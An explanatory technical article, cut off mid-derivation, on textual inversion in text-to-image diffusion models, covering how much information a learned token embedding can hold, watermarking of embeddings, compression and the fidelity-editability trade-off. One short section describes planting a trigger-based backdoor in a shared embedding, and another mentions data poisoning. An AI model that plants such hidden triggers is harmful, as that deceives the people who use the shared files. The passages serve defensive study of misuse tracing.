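# How much a learned token embedding can hold in text-to-image models, and how concepts interfere

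## How a text-to-image model uses a learned word

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It has no word for things missing from its training data, such as one family's cat or a building newer than the data. Textual inversion adds such a word by training a short list of numbers on a few pictures of the new thing, without changing the model's weights. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. People now share and sell the resulting files on platforms such as Civitai, which had about 3 million registered users according to *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

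The new word is called a learned token and is usually written S*. The list of numbers that represents it is called the learned vector (one token may have several), and the pictures the token should reproduce are called the theme images. A learned vector holds roughly a thousand numbers, while the model has about a billion weights or more. This difference raises the questions of how much meaning such a small vector can hold, and what happens to the rest of the prompt when it holds a lot.

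### From prompt to picture

Suppose S* stands for one particular toy cat and the prompt is "a photo of S* on a beach". A tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed dictionary. This prompt has seven, one per word, but rarer words are split into several tokens. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the tokeniser of the language model T5 splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of image captions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly downloadable image models, read prompts with the text half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) gives CLIP's standard settings as a limit of 77 tokens per prompt and a dictionary of 49,408 tokens, so S* becomes entry 49,409.

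Each token's vector is a row in a table. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each row has 768 numbers, and the whole table has about 38 million. Textual inversion produces only one new row, the vector for the learned token.

A network called the text encoder then turns the prompt's vectors into the signal that guides image generation. It adds a vector marking position to each token's vector, then runs the sequence through a stack of layers that mix information between positions. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, used 32 such layers in the model on which Gal and colleagues later built. The output is again one vector per position, but each vector now reflects other positions too, so the one at "beach" can contain some information about the toy cat.

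For ordinary words, the image model seems to need little of that mixing and to work out most of the sentence by itself. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's encoder output with its average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position, which removed the information it carried about the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 and two models from another open family, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, still produced images that an automated judge rated on a par with the normal ones. The result may not hold for a learned vector, which can lie far from any ordinary word.

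The picture itself starts as noise. Rombach and colleagues do not denoise pixels but a compressed grid from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that shrinks images and expands them again. In their text-to-image model a 256-pixel square becomes a grid of 32 by 32 cells with four numbers each. A denoising network estimates the noise in this grid, and the text reaches it through cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c_\theta(y),\quad V=W_V\,c_\theta(y)$$

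Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal description of the noisy grid, with one vector per location, $c_\theta(y)$ is the text encoder's output for the prompt $y$, the $W$ are weight matrices, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location has a query, and each token has a key and a value. Matching a location's query against all the keys gives scores, which softmax turns into weights that add up to one. The location then receives a mix of the values in those proportions. One token's weights across all locations form a map of the picture. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), the maps for "cat" and "bird" concentrate where the two animals appear. Because the weights at each location add up to one, the other tokens lose whatever weight S* gains there. According to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion repeats this operation at four resolutions, from 64 down to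 8.

The denoiser removes a little noise at a time; Gal and colleagues used 50 steps in their measurements. Normally it runs with the prompt and also with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward*, give this rule, classifier-free guidance, in a form that translates into noise estimates as

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

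where $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty one and $\alpha$ the guidance scale, typically 5 to 10 in the original latent diffusion model. After the last step the decoder expands the grid into the finished picture of a toy cat on a beach.

Newer models follow the same outline with different components. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a move from U-Nets, which are convolutional networks with cross-attention, to diffusion transformers. In FLUX.1, text and image tokens form one sequence and attend to each other (*NanoFLUX*, 2026). FLUX.2 wraps the prompt in a chat template, a fixed block of instructions. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that this template drew more attention than the prompt's words at 99.8% of the combinations of step, layer and attention head. Attention maps are probably a poorer guide to what a word does in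 FLUX.2 than in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### What the training changes

The denoiser acquires its skill from a simple exercise: add noise to a known image and have the network guess the noise. The diffusion loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y),\,t,\,\epsilon}\;\big\lVert\,\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,c_\theta(y)\big)-\epsilon\,\big\rVert^2$$

with $x$ a training image, $z$ its compressed grid, $y$ its caption, $\epsilon$ the random noise, $t$ a random step and $z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ the grid after noising, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ grows. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this loss small. Textual inversion keeps the loss and changes the unknown:

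$$v_*=\underset{v}{\arg\min}\;L(v),\qquad L(v)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y),\,t,\,\epsilon}\;\big\lVert\,\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,c_\theta(y(v))\big)-\epsilon\,\big\rVert^2$$

The images now come only from the theme set, and $y(v)$ is a caption in which S* has the vector $v$. Training backpropagates the error through the denoiser and the text encoder to update only $v$. The denoiser, the text encoder, the autoencoder and every other row of the token table stay fixed.

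A learned vector can only steer the fixed model toward images it can already produce. If no input would make the model draw the exact curve of the toy's tail, training the vector won't either. The training objective rewards only the reconstruction of theme images under generic captions, so if the vector also works with other words in a prompt, such as "beach", that is a by-product.

In the original set-up, Gal and colleagues used three to five images per concept, preferably with varied backgrounds or poses. They paired the images at random with neutral templates such as "a photo of a S*", "a rendering of a S*" or "a photo of a dirty S*". For an artistic style, they used "a painting in the style of S*" instead. The learned vector $v$ started as a copy of the vector for a rough one-word description, such as "sculpture" or "cat". Training took 5,000 steps with a batch size of 4, or about two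 hours per concept on two V100 GPUs. Because the captions give so little information about the images, whatever the images have in common tends to end up in $v$, which can include a shared background.

Those figures are out of date. An example in Hugging Face's *Textual Inversion*, a guide to a widely used software library, starts the token "<cat-toy>" from the word "toy" and trains it for 3,000 steps. Users can also give one token several vectors to raise what the guide calls "trainable capacity". *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that a variant that trains only the vector's direction takes about 7 minutes per subject on a single graphics card for the larger model SDXL. The paper also applies textual inversion to SANA 1.5, which pairs a diffusion transformer with the language model Gemma as text encoder, so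 the method does not depend on the 2022 architecture.

### Methods that change the weights

DreamBooth, the best-known alternative, fine-tunes the image model itself on a few pictures of the subject. Kim and colleagues note that it reproduces subjects more closely but needs more computation and storage. Wu and colleagues, in *THEMIS*, put a personalised DreamBooth model at more than 5 GB and an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at around 30 KB. A single vector of 768 four-byte numbers needs only 3 KB, so the 30 KB figure presumably covers several vectors or a good deal of packaging. LoRA lies in between. It freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of the network's matrices, as *FullFlow* (2026) does to adapt Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 to a new task. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a single 768-by-768 matrix and an inner width of 4, it has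 6,144 trainable numbers, eight times as many as a learned vector for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a LoRA usually alters many matrices. More importantly, DreamBooth and LoRA, unlike textual inversion, can teach the network to draw something it could not draw before, but they risk damaging what it could already draw. Textual inversion does not change how the model responds to prompts without S*. Kim and colleagues suggest adding LoRA to a learned vector where likeness to the subject matters most.

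### How long the vector is

The text encoder sets the length of a learned vector. Rombach and colleagues list 1,280 numbers per token for their text-to-image model. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists 768 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, 1,024 for 2.0 and 2.1, and 2,048 for the SDXL model, which joins the outputs of two encoders. One encoder, CLIP ViT-L, supplies 768 of these numbers, a width that *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) also gives, and the other supplies the remaining 1,280. Each encoder has its own token table, so a learned word in SDXL needs a row in both. Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5-XXL, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024).

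| Model | Text encoders | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion (2021) | BERT-style transformer | 1,280 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | 768 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | 1,024 |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 768 + 1,280 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | the two of SDXL, T5-XXL | 768 + 1,280 + 4,096 |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L, T5-XXL | 768 + 4,096 |

In FLUX.1, CLIP supplies only one summary vector for the whole prompt, while T5 supplies a vector for every token. *THEMIS* names CLIP ViT-L as the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the 1,024 dimensions it reports match ViT-H, the encoder that Podell and colleagues name.

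The latest systems use whole language models as text encoders. FLUX.2 has a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen Qwen3-VL, and *Lens* (2026) takes its text features from the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Published widths for such systems often describe the encoder's output rather than the row in the token table. *SeFi-Image* (2026) reports a text signal 6,144 wide for its smallest model, but this signal joins the states of several layers. *ImageTTS* (2026) explains that the small version of FLUX.2 joins three layers. If *SeFi-Image* also joins three, its underlying vectors have 2,048 numbers.

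### Triggers and backdoors

A learned vector can hold both a likeness and a hidden response to certain words. In *THEMIS*, Wu and colleagues trained a token for the Eiffel Tower that behaves normally in "an art work of S*" but produces a red teapot when the prompt also contains "on fire". This trained link between a trigger ("on fire") and a target image (the teapot) is a backdoor, and it apparently leaves ordinary prompts unaffected. Most earlier backdoors in image generators were in the model's weights, but Wu and colleagues put this one in the learned vector to censor abusive uses of a shared embedding. The same few hundred or thousand numbers have to encode both the tower and the link to the teapot.

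### Fidelity, editability and the scores for them

Fidelity is how closely the generated images resemble the theme images. Editability is how well the other words of the prompt still take effect beside S*. If the images show the toy cat perfectly but never the beach, the token has high fidelity and low editability.

Most studies measure both with CLIP. Its image encoder $f_I$ and its text encoder $f_T$ map pictures and captions into one space, where a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. For a generated image $\tilde x$, a theme image $x$ and a prompt $y$, the two scores are cosines:

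$$\mathrm{CLIP}_{img}=\frac{f_I(\tilde x)\cdot f_I(x)}{\lVert f_I(\tilde x)\rVert\,\lVert f_I(x)\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{CLIP}_{txt}=\frac{f_I(\tilde x)\cdot f_T(y)}{\lVert f_I(\tilde x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(y)\rVert}$$

Gal and colleagues computed the CLIP image score by generating 64 pictures from "A photo of S*" and averaging their similarity to the theme images. For the CLIP text score, they used harder prompts, such as "A photo of S* on the moon" or "Elmo holding a S*", and compared the pictures with the prompt minus its placeholder ("A photo of on the moon"), since CLIP has no entry for S*. An empty lunar landscape can therefore get a very high text score, so both scores are needed to judge a learned word.

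In practice, neither scale runs from zero to one. In *THEMIS*, images from normally trained tokens still had image scores of 0.49 to 0.56 when compared with target images unrelated to their training, so a score of 0.5 means roughly no resemblance. Text scores fall in a narrower range. In the same experiments, prompts that worked normally scored between about 0.25 and 0.29, and prompts that triggered a backdoor scored between 0.20 and 0.23, so differences in the second decimal place matter.

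CLIP scores also fail to capture some differences that people notice. Gal and colleagues warn that CLIP responds weakly to shape, which is often what distinguishes one toy cat from another. Spingarn and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found CLIP largely insensitive to word order and to relations between objects, so the text score may not drop when the prompt asks for a black box on a white one and the image shows the reverse. In a user study by Podell and colleagues, participants strongly preferred SDXL to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but CLIP scores did not reflect the improvement.

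Human ratings are an obvious way to check CLIP scores. Gal and colleagues collected 1,200 questionnaire responses, which showed the same trade-off between fidelity and editability as their CLIP scores, so the scores are adequate for detecting large differences between methods. Kim and colleagues instead used newer models, DINOv2 to measure likeness to the subject and SigLIP to measure agreement with the prompt, and added a study with 100 participants. Their scores cannot be compared with CLIP scores from other papers, even where the subjects and prompts are similar.

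## What the capacity of an embedding means and how it has been measured

The capacity of a learned vector can mean four things. Storage is the number of bits it takes to write the vector down. Range is the variety of images the fixed model can produce as the vector varies. Recoverable bits are the length of the message that someone can read back from the generated images without seeing the vector. The number of links is how many triggers can each produce a planted target image through the same vector.

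A vector can have a lot of one kind of capacity and little of another, so measuring one kind gives only weak evidence about the other three. Saving a vector with 32 bits per number instead of 16 doubles the storage but doesn't change the images. If a model could draw only a cathedral and a toy cat, the two pictures would look nothing alike, yet you could learn just one bit about the vector from seeing one of them. Another model might draw 256 versions of the toy cat that a trained detector can tell apart but people cannot. Its range would be very narrow, but each picture would carry eight bits. If twenty forbidden words all produce the same red teapot, the vector has twenty links, but you can learn from the teapot only that at least one of those words was in the prompt. The 256 cats need no links.

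### From stored bits to visible ones

Storage is the easiest measure of capacity to calculate. A vector in the original latent diffusion model has 1,280 numbers, which take up 40,960 bits (5,120 bytes) at 32 bits each. A vector in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits (1,536 bytes) at 16 bits each. That is enough to distinguish $2^{12{,}288}$ vectors, a number with 3,700 digits.

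Very few of those differences show up in a picture. Let $M$ be a message that someone hides in a vector $V$, let $X$ be an image generated from that vector, and let $\hat M$ be the message that a reader extracts from the image alone. Then

$$I(M;\hat M)\;\le\; I(V;X)\;\le\; H(V)\;\le\; d\,b$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. $H(V)$ is the entropy of the vector, $d$ is how many numbers it has and $b$ is the number of bits in each. Information can get lost between the vector and the reader, but nothing on the way can add any. The 12,288 bits are a ceiling, and a very loose one.

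Some of the loss happens inside the fixed model. The text encoder and the denoiser were not trained to produce a different image for every possible vector, so many vectors lead to images that look the same. For example, changing the last digits of one number in a vector usually has no visible effect.

The random starting noise hides further differences. The same vector produces a cat sitting on the left in one image and a cat lying on the right in the next, so a reader can only use features that stay constant across images. But if the reader knows the prompt and the starting noise, and the sampler adds no noise along the way, the picture is a fixed function of the vector, and much smaller changes become detectable. Seeing several pictures from the same token also reveals more than seeing just one.

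The other words in the prompt can also remove information from the image. If part of a message is encoded in the colour of the cat's fur, the prompt "a pencil sketch of S*" erases it. Only features that survive most prompts therefore count towards the embedding's capacity.

### A message hidden beside a concept

Watermarking gives the most direct measurement of recoverable bits. *Catch You Everything Everywhere* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) describes concept watermarking, a scheme designed to let platforms trace people who misuse a shared token. Each user downloads a slightly different version of the same learned vector, and the platform can read the version number from any image made with it.

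The method trains two networks, an encoder and a decoder, around a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5. The encoder $E$ is a small U-Net that takes the learned vector $s$ and a message $m$ of $q$ bits. The message is repeated to match the length of the vector, so an 8-bit message is repeated 96 times for a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder outputs a marked vector of the same size as the original. Stable Diffusion draws one set of images from the original vector and another from marked ones. The decoder, an EfficientNet-B3 image classifier, is trained to recover the message from the marked images. It has two outputs per bit, and the larger one decides whether the bit is 0 or 1. Each concept has its own encoder and decoder.

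The training loss has four parts:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{Msg}}+L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\lVert s-E(s,m)\rVert^2+\mu\,L_{\mathrm{Cst}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{Msg}}$ penalises wrongly decoded bits. $L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is the negative CLIP similarity between marked and unmarked images, and it keeps the concept recognisable. The third term, with $\lambda=10$, holds the marked vector close to the original early in training and drops out once the two have been close for long enough. The last term, with $\mu=0.01$, compares the directions in which different messages shift the vector:

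$$L_{\mathrm{Cst}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle r_i,r_j\rangle,\qquad r_i=\frac{E(s,m_i)-s}{\lVert E(s,m_i)-s\rVert}$$

for the $N$ messages in a batch. Minimising it spreads the messages out, so that small damage to a vector is less likely to turn one message into another. To save memory, the gradient passes back through only the last three denoising steps. In a second stage, the decoder alone trains on images with added noise, blur, cropping and other distortions.

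Feng and colleagues tested ten concepts: five people, two art styles and three kinds of object. With an 8-bit message in a one-vector token and simple prompts such as "A photo of S*", the decoder got 0.3% of bits wrong and recovered the whole message from 97.4% of images. They then had GPT-3.5 write 64 varied prompts for each category, such as the person playing guitar in a forest. Bit errors rose to 3.6%, and full recovery fell to 83.7%. If those errors were spread evenly and independently, only about 75% of images would have all eight bits right, so the errors must cluster in some images or concepts. Tokens for people had more errors than tokens for objects or styles.

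Moving the marked vector from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 1.4 lowered full recovery to 87.5%. Raising the guidance scale from 5 to 10 increased it from 93.3% to 98.1%, presumably because guidance amplifies the prompt's effect, including that of the mark.

The mark degraded the concept only slightly. The CLIP image score, where 100 is a perfect match, fell from 81.45 to 79.73. The 81.45 comes from comparing two batches of images generated with the same unmarked token, so it is about as high as the score can go in practice. The CLIP text score fell from 25.52 to 24.78.

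Two further experiments indicate how the images carry the message. In one, the researchers put conventional pixel watermarks on the theme images and then ran ordinary textual inversion. Images generated with the resulting tokens had 50% to 52% of the bits wrong, which is no better than chance. In the other, which used a single concept, they trained a new token on images generated from a marked one, as an attacker might. The new token still carried the message, with 0.9% of bits wrong and full recovery from 93.8% of images. So the message probably consists of features that Stable Diffusion can draw and textual inversion can learn, such as slight changes in the subject's appearance, rather than a fine pattern of pixels.

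The message also does not depend on the fine digits of the vector. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was added to the numbers in the vector, 94.8% of messages were still recovered in full. For numbers up to 0.1, neighbouring values in the 16-bit format are at most 0.00006 apart, so the noise's standard deviation was more than 150 times this spacing. At least seven of the sixteen bits in such a number therefore contributed nothing to the message. Multiplying the whole vector by a quarter, however, left only 26.6% of messages intact.

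### Why eight bits are a lower bound

A successful watermark proves that the vector has room for at least that message beside the concept. It does not prove that there is no room for a longer one, and the tests with other message lengths suggest that there is. Feng and colleagues ran these on one concept, without the second training stage:

| Message length | Wrong bits | Full recovery | Information per image | Image score | Text score |
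|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.2% | 99.2% | 3.9 bits | 83.23 | 25.26 |
| 8 bits | 0.3% | 98.0% | 7.8 bits | 81.76 | 25.03 |
| 12 bits | 1.0% | 90.6% | 11.0 bits | 81.70 | 25.71 |

The information column follows from the error rate. For random messages of $q$ bits with an average bit error $p$, an image delivers at least

$$q\,\big[1-h(p)\big],\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Full recovery gets worse at 12 bits, which looks like a vector filling up. But the information delivered still grows almost in proportion to the length of the message. In a vector close to its limit, the extra errors would cancel most of the gain from the extra bits. The text score does not fall either, though a single concept is thin evidence for any trend in these scores. By the same formula, the 8-bit marks still delivered at least 6.2 bits per image with the varied prompts.

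The training method also strongly affected the result. When the gradient passed back through only one denoising step, the decoder recovered 18.3% of 8-bit messages in full. This rose to 23.0% with two steps and 98.0% with three, the most the researchers' GPU memory allowed. Replacing the U-Net encoder with a transformer cut full recovery to 9.0%. The image model and the vector's length of 768 numbers were the same in every test, so the low recovery rates came from training and do not show that the vector is too small to hold eight bits.

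Twelve bits are about a thousandth of the 12,288 bits stored. The count excludes the information that defines the concept itself, since the decoder only has to tell versions of one concept apart. It also can't be converted into a number of links, because the watermark appears in every image, while a backdoor must stay hidden until its trigger appears and then change the picture completely.

Feng and colleagues expect that tokens with more vectors could carry longer messages, but they did not test this. Their longest message was 12 bits. Their method reappeared in a workshop paper by Feng, He and colleagues (2025), *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models*. *TokenTrace* (2026) extends watermarking of learned tokens to attributing several concepts.

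### Whole pictures stored as text vectors

Image compression is harder than watermarking because the vectors have to reproduce one particular picture. Pan, Zhou and Tian (2022) made an early attempt in *Extreme Generative Image Compression by Learning Text Embedding from Diffusion Models*. They applied the textual inversion loss to a single photograph, keeping Stable Diffusion 1.4 fixed. They bypassed the text encoder and trained 64 vectors of 768 numbers in place of its output, rather than one vector at its input. Each picture took 4,000 training steps.

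They compressed these 49,152 numbers by arranging them as a small colour image and running an existing image compressor on it. They included this step in the training so that the vectors could adapt to it. A photograph of 512 by 768 pixels then needed about 0.06 bits per pixel, or some 23,600 bits in total. That is roughly 370 bits per vector and half a bit per number, 3% of the storage needed at 16 bits per number. This total is an upper limit on how much information about the photograph the 64 vectors gave the model, since a compressed file cannot hold more information than its length. The limit does not apply to vectors trained in another way.

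Even with 64 vectors, random sampling did not guarantee that the output would resemble the original, so Pan and colleagues also stored a tiny compressed copy of the photograph and used it to correct the image at every denoising step. This brought the total to 0.07 bits per pixel. The results looked very realistic but matched the originals less closely than those of two rival methods at similar file sizes, with a pixel accuracy of 20.6 decibels against 24.4 and 24.9. Repeated runs from one stored file differed in details such as the size and position of painted lines. This agrees with how textual inversion normally works, in that the vectors determine what kind of thing is drawn and much of how it looks, but the starting noise still determines many of the details.

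Layout seems especially hard to put into text. In *Text + Sketch*, Lei, Uslu and colleagues (2023) stored a picture as ordinary words by searching for a prompt with high CLIP similarity to the image. This took 0.002 to 0.003 bits per pixel, or about 800 to 1,200 bits for a photograph of the size above. The reconstructions kept the subject but put objects in the wrong places. Adding words was not a solution, because earlier experiments had found that the CLIP score stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens. Giving a compressed outline drawing to a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts such drawings restored the layout. This is a limit of range, since a longer description does not help if the model cannot turn it into a layout.

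Later compressors moved away from learned text vectors. *Towards Extreme Image Compression with Latent Feature Guidance and Diffusion Prior* (2024) argues that feeding an embedding to an unchanged image model wastes much of that model's ability, and trains the compressor together with the generator. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Lowrate Image Compression with Semantic Residual Coding and Compression-aware Diffusion*, consider learned continuous vectors unsuitable for compression because they have so many dimensions. They instead send dictionary indices of ordinary words together with compressed image features. In their comparison, this method had a perceptual error (LPIPS) of 0.46 at 0.0028 bits per pixel, while *Text + Sketch* had an error of 0.586 with ten times as many bits. They also found that adding fresh noise during sampling made the reconstructions less consistent.

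Diffusion models are now one of three main families of generative image compressors, according to *CADC* (2026), and *StableCodec* (2025) reports that they produce highly realistic images at less than 0.05 bits per pixel. This is not evidence that text vectors hold more than they seemed to in 2022, because the 2024 and 2025 systems described above store much of the information about the picture as image features and use newly trained networks to help reconstruct it.

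### One vector in a language model

The largest figure for how much a single trained vector can hold comes from research on text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector in front of a passage and optimised it until a frozen language model could reproduce the passage. The technique resembles textual inversion, with a passage of text in place of the theme images.

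They counted a length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. They also measured information gain: how many fewer bits the model needs to encode the passage when it has the vector. For passages from old books, the results include:

| Language model | Numbers in the vector | Storage at 16 bits | Longest passage | Information gain | Share of storage |
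|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12,288 bits | 80 tokens | 396 bits | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 160 tokens | 793 bits | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 512 tokens | 2,120 bits | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 bits | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits | 7.4% |

The vector stored the text, and the model was not just recalling books it had seen. Fan fiction published after the models were trained gave nearly the same results, and Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The length limit depended on how hard the passage was to predict. Each model had a roughly constant information gain and could reproduce a passage that contained less information than that.

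Some of this should carry over to image models. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B take vectors of the same length, but Llama recovered more than two and a half times as much information from one. The fixed network that reads the vector therefore matters as much as the number of dimensions, and a learned vector for one image model may hold more or less than an equally long vector for another. Image embeddings probably also use only a small share of their storage. When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same passage from different random starts, the results were hardly more alike than vectors for different passages. Many of the possible vectors therefore produce the same output as others.

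The number of tokens a model could reproduce grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, close to the longest text it can process. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors, although its growth was somewhat less than proportional. This supports the expectation that a token with several vectors could carry a longer watermark, but the image model might not use them as well.

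The figure of 1,568 tokens does not carry over to text-to-image models. In the language model, the vector has to produce only one output, with no random starting noise and nothing else in the prompt. A learned token for a toy cat has to give a recognisable cat from any starting noise and still let "on a beach" take effect. The language model's solutions also seem brittle, since points halfway between two vectors for the same passage failed to reproduce it perfectly. Pythia-160M is a better comparison because its vector has 768 numbers, as many as one for Stable Diffusion 1.5. That vector delivered about 400 bits, while the watermark delivered 11 under far harder conditions.

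## How well one vector can hold one concept

In ordinary personalisation, a learned vector only has to make the fixed model draw one particular thing recognisably in whatever setting the prompt describes. In 2022, Gal and colleagues reported evidence that "a single word embedding is sufficient for capturing unique and varied concepts". Their concepts included toys, a teapot, a skull mug, a headless sculpture and the styles of individual artists. They also learned a replacement for the word "doctor" from a small, diverse set of pictures, and it produced doctors of more varied gender and ethnicity than the original word did.

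To test the claim, they compared learned words with human descriptions. Workers on the task marketplace Mechanical Turk looked at four pictures of a concept and described it so that an artist could recreate it. Each concept got five captions of up to 12 words and five of up to 30. Images generated from these captions showed the object's most obvious features but lost details such as the colour pattern on the teapot, and the skull mug was hard to describe. They also gave pictures as prompts to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. It drew more appealing versions of a simple, well-known object (Aladdin's lamp) but struggled with the details of the mug and the teapot. The learned words reproduced more of those details.

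The comparison somewhat favours the learned words, because Gal and colleagues picked the best of 16 images for their own method and the best of six for DALL-E 2. They also note that their images are "still variations that may differ from the source". By CLIP image score, these variations were about as similar to the theme images as the theme images were to one another. CLIP does not respond well to shape, however, so this score does not establish a nearly perfect match. One vector is therefore "sufficient" for a recognisable variation of the object, but not for an exact likeness.

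### Fidelity against editability

The more closely a learned vector reproduces its concept, the less closely the image usually follows the rest of the prompt. The text encoder and the denoiser learned to combine vectors by training on ordinary words, so they probably handle a learned vector best when it lies near those words. But a vector very near "cat" just means "cat", so capturing details that no word describes requires moving it away from ordinary words, into regions where the networks were not trained to combine it with other words, such as "beach". Because the training captions are generic, the loss does not penalise this move.

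Gal and colleagues tried several ways to improve on the single vector. In some runs they gave the token two or three vectors from the start, and in others they added a second vector after 2,000 steps and a third after 4,000. Fidelity stayed about the same, but editability became considerably worse. Penalizing the distance between the learned vector and the vector for a rough description, such as "sculpture", made the token easier to edit but lost details of the object. They also gave each training image its own extra token, with captions of the form "A photo of S* with S_i", hoping these tokens would capture the backgrounds and leave only the shared object in S*. This did not improve on the single-vector method either. Changing the learning rate for a single vector produced the same trade-off between likeness and editability, with a high rate favoring likeness and a low rate favoring editability.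 The paper plots these scores but does not give their values.

Human captions did worse than the learned token S* at both likeness and editing. Gal and colleagues suspect that the model responds to only some of the words in a long description, and so may ignore the setting. In tests with 1 to 25 training images of the headless sculpture, results were best at about five. Larger sets pushed the vector farther from the embeddings of ordinary words and made it harder to edit, with hardly any gain in fidelity.

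In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025), Styborski, Lyu and colleagues trained a single vector for each of ten objects on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives their results for unpoisoned pictures. Likeness is the DINOv2 similarity to the theme images, and the prompt score is a CLIP score on a different scale from the cosines above.

| Training steps | Learning rate | Likeness | Prompt score |
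|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

In the short runs, a higher learning rate improves both scores, because the vector still lacks the object's basic features. In the long runs, a better likeness comes with a lower prompt score. The trade-off seems to begin only once the vector has captured those features.

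Kim and colleagues measured the effect of pulling the learned vector towards an ordinary word. They added $-\kappa\,\mu^{T}u$ to the loss of their direction-only variant, where $u$ is the learned vector's direction, $\mu$ is the direction of a word such as "dog" and $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull. On SDXL, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.0001 and then to 0.0005 lowered likeness from 0.507 to 0.450 and then 0.278, and raised the prompt score from 0.436 to 0.522 and then 0.688.

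*MultiCompose* (2026) ranks 73 token embeddings in SDXL's second text encoder by their closeness to the centre of the group. Custom Diffusion, which also fine-tunes part of the image model, produced a token for a particular dog that ranked 72nd, the second furthest from the centre. This token reproduced the look of the reference pictures but combined badly with words such as "guitar". The *MultiCompose* token for the dog ranked 33rd, which the paper describes as far enough out to hold the dog's identity and close enough in to combine with other words. The comparison covers only one dog and relies on a two-dimensional map that distorts distances, so it is weak evidence for the idea.

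Ordinary training evidently does not use all of a vector's capacity, so the trade-off between likeness and editability is not a fixed limit set by the number of dimensions. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, plain textual inversion on SDXL scored 0.561 for likeness and 0.292 for following the prompt. CrossInit, a variant with a different starting point and an added penalty, scored 0.545 and 0.464, a large gain in editability for a very small loss of likeness. On the smaller SANA 1.5 model, the direction-only variant raised the prompt score from 0.621 to 0.744 and left likeness unchanged at 0.48. Much of that gain comes from avoiding vectors with too large a norm, which can overpower the rest of the prompt.

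### The vector or the model

If the toy cat's tail keeps coming out wrong, the vector may be too small to specify the tail, or the fixed model may be unable to draw it from any input. Poor results alone are not enough to determine which is the cause.

The training loss offers a way to separate the causes. Let $\hat v$ be the vector that training found, let $c$ be any set of text signals that could be fed to the denoiser's cross-attention layers, and let $\theta$ be the denoiser's weights. The avoidable error then splits into three parts:

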